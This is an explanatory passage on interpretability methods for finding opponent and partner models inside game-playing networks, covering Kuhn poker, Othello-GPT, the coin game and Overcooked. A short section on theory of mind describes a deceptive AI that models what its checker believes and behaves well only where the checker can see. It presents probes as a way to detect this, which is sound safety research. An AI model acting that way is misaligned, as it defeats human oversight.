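# Locating representations of other agents' intentions inside game-playing networks

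## What it means for a network to represent another player

Opponent modelling means predicting something about another player, such as its next move, its style or its goal, from what that player has done so far. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines such a model as a function that takes part of the history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent. The name dates from early work on chess and similar contests, but researchers now use it for partners as well as rivals.

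For decades, people wrote models of other players by hand. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player counts how often the other has made each choice and expects the same frequencies to continue. A neural network that learns a game from data has no such counter unless someone builds one in. If it still forms an estimate of the other player, that estimate is somewhere among thousands of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute internally, look for such estimates.

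### A three-card example

A small version of poker that Harold Kuhn published in 1950 illustrates what a network could represent about another player. The deck has three cards: a King, a Queen and a Jack. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must then match it (call) or give up the pot (fold). If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

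Say you hold the Queen and have declined to bet, and your opponent now bets. You know its habits: it always bets the King, and it bets the Jack one time in three. Before the bet, King and Jack were equally likely. Afterwards,

P(King | bet) = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 75%.

Calling loses one chip against a King and wins three against a bluff, so on average it brings in −1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 0. Bluffing with one Jack in three is a good rate for the bluffer because you gain nothing by calling more or less often. Against someone who bets every Jack, the chance of a King drops to 50% and calling earns a chip on average. Against someone who never bluffs, calling loses a chip.

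A network playing poker could encode several different things about its opponent. One is the opponent's hidden card. Another is the opponent's general strategy, the rule that turns its cards into bets over many hands. A third is the opponent's skill, or how well that rule does against good players. Skill is coarser than strategy, since two opponents with quite different habits can be equally strong. The fourth is whether the opponent intends to bluff on this particular hand.

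An opponent's intention is easy to confuse with the card they hold. After the opponent bets, the card determines whether they are bluffing, because a bet with the Jack is a bluff and a bet with the King is not. A researcher who found a "bluff detector" in a network at that point could not distinguish it from a Jack detector. Intention and card can be distinguished before the bet, since an opponent with the Jack bluffs in one hand out of three and checks (does not bet) in the others. But if the opponent chooses at random at the last moment, there is no earlier intention to find, and the best possible forecast of a bluff with the Jack remains one in three.

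Good play doesn't require a model of the opponent. Kuhn worked out betting and calling frequencies that nobody can exploit, and a player who sticks to them can ignore who the opponent is. Researchers therefore have to check each strong network to see whether it has an opponent model.

### Tools for looking inside

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as turning negative values into zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*), and the numbers they produce are called activations. In a poker network, the input might be your card and the bets so far, and the output might be the probabilities of calling and folding.

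Most of the networks relevant here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Each transformer layer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it rather than overwriting it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write this rule as h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), where h is the residual stream and F_ℓ is what layer ℓ computes from it. In the chess-playing transformer that Karvonen (2024) built for *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, the residual stream holds 512 numbers for each character of the game record.

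A probe is a formula that predicts a fact, such as the opponent's card, from a network's activations. To build one for the poker network, a researcher freezes the network, runs it through thousands of hands, records the activations along with the card the opponent held, and fits the formula to those records. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations, which might be high for a King and low for a Jack. It is restricted in this way because a more powerful probe might learn to work out the card by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

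Steering writes on the whiteboard instead. The researcher picks a direction p in the space of activations, often one that a probe has found, and replaces x with x + αp, where α sets the strength of the push. Karvonen used this to delete a pawn. The network was about to move a white pawn from c2, so Karvonen subtracted the "my pawn on c2" vector from the residual stream and left the text of the game untouched. Over 5,000 positions treated this way, 92% of the larger network's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, compared with about 41% when Karvonen did not intervene. The edit was not clean, though. In the c2 example the other pawns became fainter in the probe's reading too. (The same trick works with a vector for player skill.)

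Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose the poker network calls 80% of the time against an opponent who has often bluffed and 10% of the time against one who has never bluffed, and that copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second raises the second figure to 45%. Van Duijn and colleagues give the usual score, the share of the gap that the patch restores, which here is (45 − 10) / (80 − 10), or one half. The layer therefore carries a good part of whatever distinguishes the two opponents, but the score alone does not show that this is how often the player bluffs.

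Probes need labels, and nobody has a list of everything a network might encode. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. Researchers then look at when each item, or feature, is active. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on a chess network and as many on an Othello network. One chess feature responded to a knight on f3 belonging to the player about to move. Another responded to a rook attacking a queen anywhere on the board. Many others only tracked surface details of the input, such as the presence of a certain symbol.

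### Decodable, computed, used

"The network represents its opponent" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence. The terms below follow, loosely, the definitions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*

The weakest claim is that information about the opponent is *decodable*, meaning that a simple probe can recover it from the activations. The evidence is how much more accurate the probe is than guessing on games it was not trained on.

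A stronger claim is that the network *computed* the information rather than passing along something already plain in its input. A probe can be accurate even when this claim is false, as the poker example shows. If the network holds the Queen, a probe that predicts a King after every opponent bet and a Jack after every check will be right in five hands out of six. The network never saw the opponent's card, but the probe can reach this accuracy using only one piece of the input, whether the opponent bet.

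*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input already predict the answer, and the ceiling is the best prediction possible from the whole input. Only a score in the headroom between them can show that the network worked something out. In the one-hand game against a familiar opponent, the floor and ceiling are both 83%, so no probe for the card could show this. There is headroom when opponents differ and the network has to infer from earlier hands which kind it faces.

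Li, Viégas and Wattenberg apply a similar condition to the output. Finding a variable inside a network is unsurprising if the training task amounts to reporting that variable. This matters especially for intentions, because a network trained to predict the other player's next move will represent its prediction in its last layers almost by construction.

The strongest claim is that the network *uses* the information, so that its choices depend on it. Decoding the information accurately from the activations cannot establish this, because activations have hundreds of dimensions, and some weighted sum of them may track a fact that no later layer uses. Testing the claim requires changing the encoded fact, by steering or patching, while leaving the input alone, and checking whether behaviour changes in the way the new fact would call for. If the poker network's estimate is pushed towards an opponent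 who bluffs a lot, the network should call more often with the Queen. The dependence can also be partial, since an estimate may influence the decision while other, cruder rules mostly determine it.

### How Othello-GPT set the pattern

The standard demonstration of this concerns a board rather than a player. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid, and each new disc must trap a line of the other side's discs, which then change colour. The training data contained only the names of squares, a vocabulary of 60 words, with no statement of the rules or description of the board.

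After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Linear probes that labeled each square black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly larger, non-linear probe reduced the error to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network had an error of around 26%. To test whether the network used this representation, they edited the activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered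 board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, so that the labels swap every turn. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% for colours. Editing also became simpler. Adding one vector per layer flipped a disc, and the predictions then fitted the new board with 0.10 errors per position. In hindsight, this coding makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both sides when written in terms of mine and yours, whereas a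 network that represented discs as black and white would need two versions. Karvonen later trained chess probes using the same kind of relative labels.

Garg's reanalysis shows how much the probe's accuracy depended on relabelling discs from colour to "mine" and "yours". Guessing each disc's colour from who placed it, ignoring flips, is correct on 80% of squares, but the linear colour probe scored only 74%. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the same baseline scores 81% and the probe reaches 99%, so the network has computed the flips.

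Later work has mostly extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on a mixture of rule sets and found that a vector learned under one set of rules edits the board nearly as well under another. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, OthelloGPT often computes the legal moves before its board is complete. This differs from the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates the board and then picks legal moves from it. The network seems to have shortcuts as well as a board, and the same could easily be true of a network with an opponent model.

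Othello-GPT has no opponent model in any interesting sense. In its board representation, "yours" refers to the other side's discs. The move list fully determines the position, so nothing is hidden, and the players in the random games had no plans. Researchers can use the same method to look for opponent models in other networks, but the variables a network uses may not be the ones they would write down first.

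### Theory of mind, and why deception comes into it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do. In the classic test, Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, someone moves it to the green one while he is out, and the person being tested has to say where he will look. Answering correctly by using theory of mind requires keeping two records, one of where the chocolate is and one of where Maxi thinks it is. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a correct answer doesn't show that a language model keeps both, since it may have seen the story in training. A probe can check for the second record. Researchers can then test whether the model relies on that record by changing it from blue to green and seeing whether the answer changes too.

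By this standard, much of what a game-playing network might represent about its opponent, such as the opponent's cards or skill rating, falls short of theory of mind because it is not a mental state. Mental states include an intention to bluff and the opponent's belief about the network's own cards.

People who worry about deceptive AI are most interested in that last kind of belief. To create a false belief deliberately, a system needs some estimate of what its target believes now and how a given message would change that. In the case they fear most, the target is the person or program checking the system's work, and the system behaves well only where the checker can see. If the system's activations encode an estimate of the target's beliefs, a probe might detect it before any harm is done, which would complement probes trained to detect deception itself.

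However, a player can bluff without representing what others believe, and can represent what others believe without trying to deceive them. A few lines of code with a random number generator can produce Kuhn's one-in-three bluff, while good teachers and bridge partners track other people's beliefs with no wish to mislead. Finding that a model tracks others' beliefs would therefore be much stronger evidence about its abilities than about how it will behave.

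It would also matter whether the model uses those beliefs when it acts, and not only when someone asks about them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the experiment that would settle this for language models acting as agents. Researchers would alter a represented belief during a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and observe what the model plays. As of October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this.

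## Choosing a game, a network and a hidden variable

A search for an opponent model starts with a hidden variable, a fact that matters to play but is not given in the network's input. The coin game that Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built for *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has a particularly clear one. Two agents walk around an eight-by-eight grid with twelve coins, four in each of three colours. At the start, the program gives each agent a goal colour that its partner cannot see. Both agents receive the same reward at the end: the square of the number of coins they collected together in one goal colour, plus the square for the other goal colour, minus the square for the third colour. A pair that collects four coins of each goal colour earns 16 + 16 = 32. If the pair swaps two coins of one goal colour for two of the third colour, the reward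 drops to 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. The agents can't send messages, so each has to work out its partner's colour from the coins the partner goes for.

The partner's colour meets four conditions that make a hidden variable usable. First, the program records it, which provides labels for a probe. Second, it changes from game to game. If every partner collected red, the network could learn to collect red, and a probe would have nothing to tell apart. Third, it affects the reward, so training favours networks that infer it. Fourth, the input doesn't include it directly but does contain clues in the partner's moves, without which no network could estimate it.

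How much an input reveals about a hidden variable is not always obvious. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same moment and a table of payoffs sets their points. The hidden variables included how often the opponent chose A and which of several types of player the opponent was. Sobotka and colleagues probed the models' activations for both, and also fitted the same kind of linear formula directly to the facts stated in the prompt. The formula performed almost as well as the probe for the frequency of A, which can be estimated largely by counting past choices. For the opponent's type, the formula stayed near chance, so a probe for type has far more of the headroom that Garg asks for.

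Intentions are hard to label because a plan that a player forms for itself usually leaves no record, whereas a program can log a rating, a card or an assigned goal. Researchers often use the player's next move as a substitute, but this gives the wrong label whenever the player changes its plan.

### Six kinds of game compared

The entries for matrix games, poker and hidden-role games in the table below draw on the set-ups of Sobotka and colleagues. In their hidden-role game, The Chameleon, all players but one receive a secret word. Each player offers a one-word clue, and the group then votes on who doesn't know the word. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, write down their orders and reveal them simultaneously. The coin game stands in for cooperative navigation.

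| Game | Hidden variable | Is its true value on record? | Does it vary? | What does it affect? | What does the input give away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A player's rating | Yes, in archives of rated games | Between players | Prediction of human moves, and to a lesser extent the choice of a good move | Only indirect clues, such as mistakes, if the record lists moves alone |
| Poker | Opponents' cards and habits | Cards: yes in simulations, but real records often lack folded hands. Habits: only if a designer set them | Cards change every hand; habits only if the opponents differ | Whether to bet, call or fold | Partial clues from the betting and from one's own cards |
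| Matrix games | The opponent's strategy or type | Yes, the experimenter sets it | As much as the experimenter likes | The best reply | Strategy: nearly everything, by counting. Type: much less |
| Diplomacy | Planned orders, including whether a player will keep a promise | Orders yes, plans usually no | Every turn | Whom to trust, attack or support | Messages that announce a plan, truthfully or not |
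| Hidden-role games | Who has the secret role | Yes, the program assigns it | Every game | Votes and clues | Partial clues from what players say |
| Cooperative navigation | The partner's goal | Yes, the program assigns it | Every game | Where to go and what to collect | More with each step; late in a game the goal may be obvious |

Chess is good for studying how networks represent players' skill but poor for studying intentions, because its archives hold millions of ratings and hardly any plans. In the coin game, the hidden variable is an actual goal with a reliable label, but the agents are small and there are only three possible goals, each a colour. Diplomacy involves the richest intentions of the three games, but they are also the most poorly recorded. Researchers can partly solve this problem by logging the plans of a program such as CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy player from 2022, which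 chooses its planned moves before it writes its messages.

### What a move predictor gains from knowing who is playing

The same game can produce a network with an opponent model or one without, depending on what the network learns to do. Consider a network that learns to predict the next move in records of human games. Let z be a hidden variable such as the skill of the player about to move. The best possible prediction is then

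p(next move | history) = Σ_z p(next move | z, history) × p(z | history).

The equation averages what each kind of player would do, weighted by how likely that kind of player is given the game so far. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why a transformer trained on poker records should form beliefs about hidden information.

Suppose half of the players in a set of chess games are strong and half are weak. In a certain position, strong players find the best move 80% of the time and weak players 30%. With no other information, the right forecast of the probability that a player finds the best move is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%.

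Now suppose the player blundered earlier in the game, in a way that weak players do 20% of the time and strong players 4%. The blunder makes a weak player five times as likely as a strong one, so

p(weak | blunder) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04) ≈ 83%,

and the forecast for the best move falls to 0.83 × 0.3 + 0.17 × 0.8 ≈ 38%. A second, equally telling blunder would raise the chance of a weak player to 96%. Albrecht and Stone call this type-based reasoning: start with a list of possible types, and after every action shift belief towards the types that predicted it best.

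Training rewards the network for picking up on a player's skill, though nobody instructs it to do so. The usual penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. After one blunder, a network that still forecasts 55% has an average penalty of 0.72 in this position, against 0.67 for one that has moved to 38%. Over millions of moves, small reductions like this favour networks that pick up on skill.

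Knowing a player's skill improves the forecast only where strong and weak players would play differently. It doesn't help if both make an obvious recapture 95% of the time. A network needs only the part of p(z | history) that changes its forecasts, so Kamel and colleagues' conclusion that it must carry at least as much information as the whole distribution is a little too strong. The network also need not store skill as a separate quantity. It could contain many small rules, such as one that lowers the forecast for a difficult move after a particular kind of blunder, without combining them into one estimate. The equation is a reason to look for a skill estimate, but a probe is needed to test whether there is one.

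Training doesn't push a network to infer a hidden variable that it already receives as an input. Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves, receives both players' ratings as inputs, so a probe that recovered a rating from its activations would have found a copy of the input.

### Why a strong player can ignore its opponent

Many strong game-playing agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can lead towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. If the players alternate seats, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. The equilibrium betting and calling frequencies in Kuhn poker are an example of such a strategy.

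Against a weak player, though, breaking even can be a poor result. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates how much an equilibrium player misses out on in the three-card poker game. One of the paper's simulated opponents, the "nit", bets and calls only with the King. Another, the "maniac", bets every King and every Jack, and calls with the Queen. An equilibrium player earns nothing on average against either of them. The best reply to each earns a quarter of a chip per hand, but the two replies are nearly opposite. The best reply to the nit is to bluff with every Jack, because the nit folds its Queens, and to fold a Queen whenever the nit bets. The best reply to the maniac is never to bluff, because the maniac calls with its Queens, and to call the maniac's bets with a Queen.

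A player who mistakes the maniac for the nit and uses the anti-nit strategy loses a third of a chip per hand. Unlike equilibrium play, exploitation (departing from equilibrium to profit from an opponent's mistakes) therefore requires a good estimate of who the opponent is.

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general reason why an agent might have no opponent model. Suppose the opponent follows a fixed rule π(o | s), the probability that it takes action o in situation s. The chance that the agent's own action a leads from s to a new situation s′ is then

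T(s, a, s′) = Σ_o π(o | s) × T(s, a, o, s′).

Ordinary trial-and-error learning is enough against a single, unchanging opponent, because the agent can treat the opponent's average behavior as part of the environment, like wind or dice. This argument fails when the opponent changes or when the agent meets several different ones.

Neither argument rules out every kind of opponent model. A poker agent at equilibrium may still benefit from estimating which cards its opponent holds in the current hand, even if it has no use for the opponent's habits. The break-even guarantee also doesn't apply to cooperative games or, in general, to games with more than two players. In the coin game, no single routine suits all partners.

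The agent's input must also contain evidence of the hidden variable. AlphaHoldem, the poker agent that Murgoci and colleagues started from, receives only the cards and bets of the current hand, so searching it for a model of an opponent's habits that show up over fifty hands would be pointless.

### Opponent models that designers build in

Ordinary training may not produce an opponent model, but designers can add one. He et al. did so in a simple football game on a grid, where the opponent attacked in some games and defended in others. They added a module, a small network that took a summary of the opponent's past behaviour as input and used it to weight the outputs of several "expert" networks. Against the attacking opponent, the agent averaged a reward of 0.870, compared with 0.811 without the module and 0.897 for an agent trained only against attackers. Against the defending opponent,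 the module made no real difference.

Raileanu and colleagues had their agent use its own network as a model of its partner. After each move by the partner, the agent runs the network from the partner's position and adjusts its guess at the partner's goal until the network would make the same move. The agent then uses this guess as an input to its next decision. In roughly 60–80% of episodes, depending on the game, the agent settled on the right goal before the end. This approach assumes that the partner behaves as the agent would, which was reasonable for these agents but is less reasonable for unfamiliar ones.

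In the football game, the summary of the opponent was designed by hand and included entries such as how often the opponent had moved towards the agent. AlphaExploitem replaces that kind of summary with a transformer that reads the full record of earlier hands. One part compresses each hand into a vector, and another combines those vectors into a description of the session. The agent trained against strong versions of itself, older versions and a set of deliberately flawed players.

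Murgoci and colleagues then tested the trained agent with the record of earlier hands hidden. Against the flawed players in Leduc poker, a six-card game with two betting rounds, the agent won 1.10 big blinds (the standard unit of stake) per hand when it could see the record and 0.54 when it couldn't. Equilibrium play would have won about 0.41, and a player who knew each opponent's strategy in advance could have won about 1.53. In the three-card game, hiding the record cut winnings from 0.38 to 0.09. In Leduc, the gain from the record was just as large against flawed players the agent had never met.

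This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on what opponents did in earlier hands. The size of the effect is less certain, because removing an input that a network has always had can damage its play in ways unrelated to opponents. The damage on Leduc was probably small, since an AlphaHoldem-style agent that never had the record won about 0.5. Murgoci and colleagues did not probe the session vector, so it is unclear whether it encodes something like "bluffs too much" or many narrower cues.

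A designer can also train a module to predict something specific about the other player. In *dou dizhu*, a three-player card game, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) uses a separate transformer to predict which of the other two players holds each unseen card. The agent uses these predictions when it searches for a move. The right target for prediction is much less clear for intentions than for cards.

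*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single prediction target by training four modules at once. The modules separately predict the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, the future state of the game and the agent's own future rewards. A learned gate, trained along with the agent's policy, mixes their outputs into a single vector. During play, the modules receive only the agent's own observations, but their training targets include private information about the opponent.

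Each of the four targets did badly in at least one of the test environments, which included football, a predator-prey game and three-card poker. The mixture matched or beat all of them in three of the four environments, but lost to one of them in poker. In poker, the agent relied most on the modules for the opponent's observation and the future state, which Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute to its need to infer the hidden card. Their work is strong evidence that the most useful information about an opponent depends on the game, but much of that information, such as the hidden card or the agent's own future reward, isn't about what the opponent intends to do.

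*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a language model, Qwen3-8B. During training, a second copy of the model plays the partner and writes out its reasoning. The method takes ten vectors from the partner's activations, spread from the start of that reasoning to the end. The main agent, which sees only its own side of the game, learns to produce ten vectors that point in the same directions, and it receives no reward for winning. When it plays, it first generates its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

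In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, this raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. An untrained agent scored 117.7 when told its partner's real intention and next action, so the vectors produced about half the gain that this information did. Training the agent to describe its partner's reasoning in words raised the score to only 97.6. Sivakumaran and colleagues also asked the agent six-option multiple-choice questions about its partner. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 62% on what the partner wanted, and from 42% to 52% on what the partner believed the agent was trying to do.

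The agent's partner in training was a copy of the same model, so the agent may have learned largely to predict what it would think in its partner's position, much as Raileanu's agents did by design. That can't fully explain the higher scores, because the trained agent still scored an average of 17 points higher than the untrained one when GPT-5.4 was the partner.

### What a module can show about networks without one

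A successful module shows that the history of play contains usable information about the other player and that an agent can benefit from it. Of the four conditions, this confirms that the variable matters and that it leaves a trace in the input. It does not show that a network without the module would learn the same thing, because the designer added a channel, a training target or both.

The coin game gives a reason for doubt, because learning to predict a partner's actions in that game was not enough to make agents act on the partner's goal. Raileanu and colleagues also trained agents that learned to predict their partner's next action but had no explicit estimate of its goal. These agents predicted about half of the actions correctly. But they picked up third-colour coins as often as coins in their partner's colour, even though third-colour coins reduced their reward and the partner's coins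 increased it.

*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) trained an agent to play Indian rummy, in which players draw and discard cards to build sequences and sets. The agent had no module for modelling opponents. A linear probe was then fitted to its activations to predict which cards the opponent held. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.744, which is the probability that it scored a random card in the opponent's hand above a random card outside it. Card counting, which treats all unseen cards as equally likely, reached 0.710. Of the thirteen cards the probe rated most likely, 47% were in the opponent's hand, compared with 37% for card counting.

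This is weak evidence that the network inferred anything. Its input includes a list of the cards the opponent has openly picked up from the discard pile, many of which the opponent will still hold. Card counting ignores that list, so the probe could have beaten card counting by reading a copy of the list from the network's activations. Probing the raw input or an untrained network would help test this, but Mohan reports neither. The agent was also first trained to imitate a handwritten program that tracks its opponent's draws and discards. Mohan trained another version without the imitation stage, and it played nearly as well, so it would be the better network to probe.

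Built-in modules can also be used to test the probes themselves, because designers know where a module's output is and often what it learned to predict. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues used a linear classifier to identify the agent's opponent from their mixed vector and, separately, from the output of the module that predicts future rewards. In all three environments where they tried this, the classifier was more accurate on both than on the output of an untrained module of the same design. In poker, its accuracy on the untrained module was close to chance. If a probing method failed on vectors like these, its failure on an ordinary network would be very weak evidence that the network lacks the representation being sought.

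## Training a probe and checking that it reads the network

To train a probe, researchers first record the activations of each layer at each move of a game, along with the true value of the hidden variable. A language model processes a whole prompt before it moves, so researchers also have to choose where in the prompt to record. Sobotka and colleagues used the activations at the last token (a word or a piece of one), because whatever influences the move has to be present there when the model chooses it.

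Suppose the label is which of three landmarks a partner is heading for. A linear probe computes one score for each landmark k,

score_k = w_k · h + b_k,

where h is the list of activations, and the weights w_k and the constant b_k are fitted to the recorded games. The landmark with the highest score is the prediction. For a layer of 128 units this comes to 3 × 129 = 387 fitted numbers.

Before fitting the probe, the researcher sets aside whole games for testing, because neighbouring positions from one game look alike and usually share a label. If some of these positions end up in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the game. *Represented but misread*, a 2026 study of whether language models recognise authorship, takes the same precaution by tuning its probes with grouped cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the data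 while keeping related examples together.

A probe's accuracy on its training games is not evidence that it reads the network. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) is an extreme case because it probed a language model with 8,192 activations per layer using only 100 labelled examples. With so many weights, a linear probe fits all the examples perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. The study therefore scored its probes only on held-out examples. It then repeated the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure how high the accuracy can get by chance.

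Fitting a separate probe for each layer and time step shows where in the network the information becomes easy to extract, and when. A single probe for all time steps would hide the timing, because it could do well on late time steps, where a partner's goal is obvious, and fail on early ones. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, the blogger calvinkcao fitted probes at specific time steps in a cooking game to predict which corridor an agent's partner would take. The score (macro F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, averaged over the corridors) was 0.344 at the start, no better than chance, and 0.903 five steps later. But by then the partner may already be walking towards the corridor, in which case its position alone would give the answer. calvinkcao later judged the choice of target overly optimistic.

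The last step is to compare the scores with baselines. The simplest baseline always guesses the commonest label. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses it to rescale a probe's accuracy:

recovery = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A probe that is right 80% of the time has a recovery of 0.5 if the most common label makes up 60% of cases, and zero if it makes up 80%. Better baselines use a predictor that has access to the game instead of always guessing the most common label, and much of the disagreement about published results is about which baseline to use.

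### Three agents and three landmarks

An early attempt to find intentions with a probe, now mostly of historical interest, used a cooperative navigation game. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to move around a flat space containing three landmarks. The shared reward was highest when every landmark had an agent close to it and no agents collided, so the agents, which had no assigned landmarks, did best by each going to a different one.

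Each agent's network received 14 numbers: its own position and velocity, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. It had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory, so its only evidence of a partner's goal was the partner's current position. After training the networks, Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps, kept a quarter for testing, and fitted a linear probe at each step to predict which landmark each agent would be covering at the end.

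The first results were inflated because the agents had developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 ended at landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, and agents 1 and 2 each went to their favourite in about three quarters of them. A probe that always predicted landmark 3 for agent 3, regardless of the activations, would have been right in 99% of those episodes.

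Matiisen and colleagues fixed this during training by shuffling the order of the agents at the start of every episode. The order determines where each partner's coordinates appear in the input, so no agent could rely on the partner in a particular position having a particular habit. Rebalancing the labels afterwards would have been a poor substitute. Agent 3 went elsewhere in only 1% of episodes, so the probe would have had very few examples of this to learn from, and agent 3's partners had little reason to work out its goal.

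With shuffled agents, a probe on the first hidden layer predicted a partner's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for chance. Accuracy rose over the episode. Probes on the second hidden layer or the raw observations were less accurate, and a probe on the agent's chosen action was close to chance. Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to model one another's intentions.

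A simpler explanation for part of that score is the agent's own plan, which the hidden layer also carries and which the probes recovered more accurately than the partners' landmarks. If the three agents always end at three different landmarks, an agent heading for landmark 1 leaves two possibilities for each partner, and guessing between them is right half the time. A probe that detected only the agent's own plan would therefore score about 50%, the bottom of the reported range.

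The exact figure depends on how often the agents succeed. In the unshuffled run they covered all three landmarks in only 48% of episodes. Suppose that in every other episode two agents end up at one landmark and the third at another. If each pair is equally likely to collide in this way, a given partner is equally likely to be at any of the three landmarks, whatever the agent's own destination, so the agent's plan is no help. With the same success rate, an own-plan probe would score

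0.48 × 1/2 + 0.52 × 1/3 ≈ 41%.

Accuracies near 70% are well above either figure, so the agent's own plan can't be the whole explanation. To remove its effect, a researcher could keep only the episodes in which agent 1 ended at landmark 1 and its partners took the other two, and train a probe to tell which partner went where. Agent 1's plan is then the same in every episode, so any accuracy above the 50% expected by chance has to come from information about the partners.

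The probes could be picking up where the agents stand rather than what they intend. They beat chance at the first time step, when there was almost no behaviour to interpret, presumably because agents tend to go to nearby landmarks. A linear probe on the observations can't make full use of this, because finding the landmark nearest to a partner means comparing distances, and no weighted sum of coordinates does that when the landmarks move from episode to episode. A layer of non-linear units makes such comparisons easier even if its weights are random. The hidden layer's advantage over the observations might therefore have appeared in an untrained network too, and Matiisen and colleagues did not report a test of one.

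The experimenters did test the agents with unfamiliar partners, placing one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always went straight to a fixed spot. Agent 3 from the unshuffled run completed the task 78% of the time when its favourite landmark was left free, and at most 5% of the time when a different one was. Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with Sheldons as with each other, which is decent evidence that they responded to their partners' positions or destinations. Probing them during those games would have been more informative, because the experimenters assign a Sheldon's goal and can make it independent of its starting position. A probe for that goal should then start at chance and improve only as the Sheldon moves.

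A more recent experiment has better controls, though it looks for a partner's ability rather than its intention. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with memory to play the cooking game Overcooked. Each partner was fast or slow at preparing ingredients and fast or slow at serving soup, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. The agent's input didn't include the partner's speeds, and the test partners had combinations of speeds that the agent had not met in training.

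At the start of an episode, linear probes on the agent's memory predicted the partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random data, but their predictions improved as the agent and partner played. Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the same probes on two comparison agents, one trained with a single partner and the other trained with many but unable to assign jobs. The probes also improved over the episode for both of these agents, but less.

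The agent trained with a single partner is a particularly useful comparison because it never had a reason to tell partners apart. Its memory still carried some information about how fast a new partner was, probably because a fast partner changes what happens in the kitchen and the memory records those changes. A probe can therefore beat chance by picking up this kind of by-product. Only the margin over the comparison agents points to learned partner modelling, and it was largest over the agent that couldn't assign jobs.

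### Forecasting attacks in Dota 2

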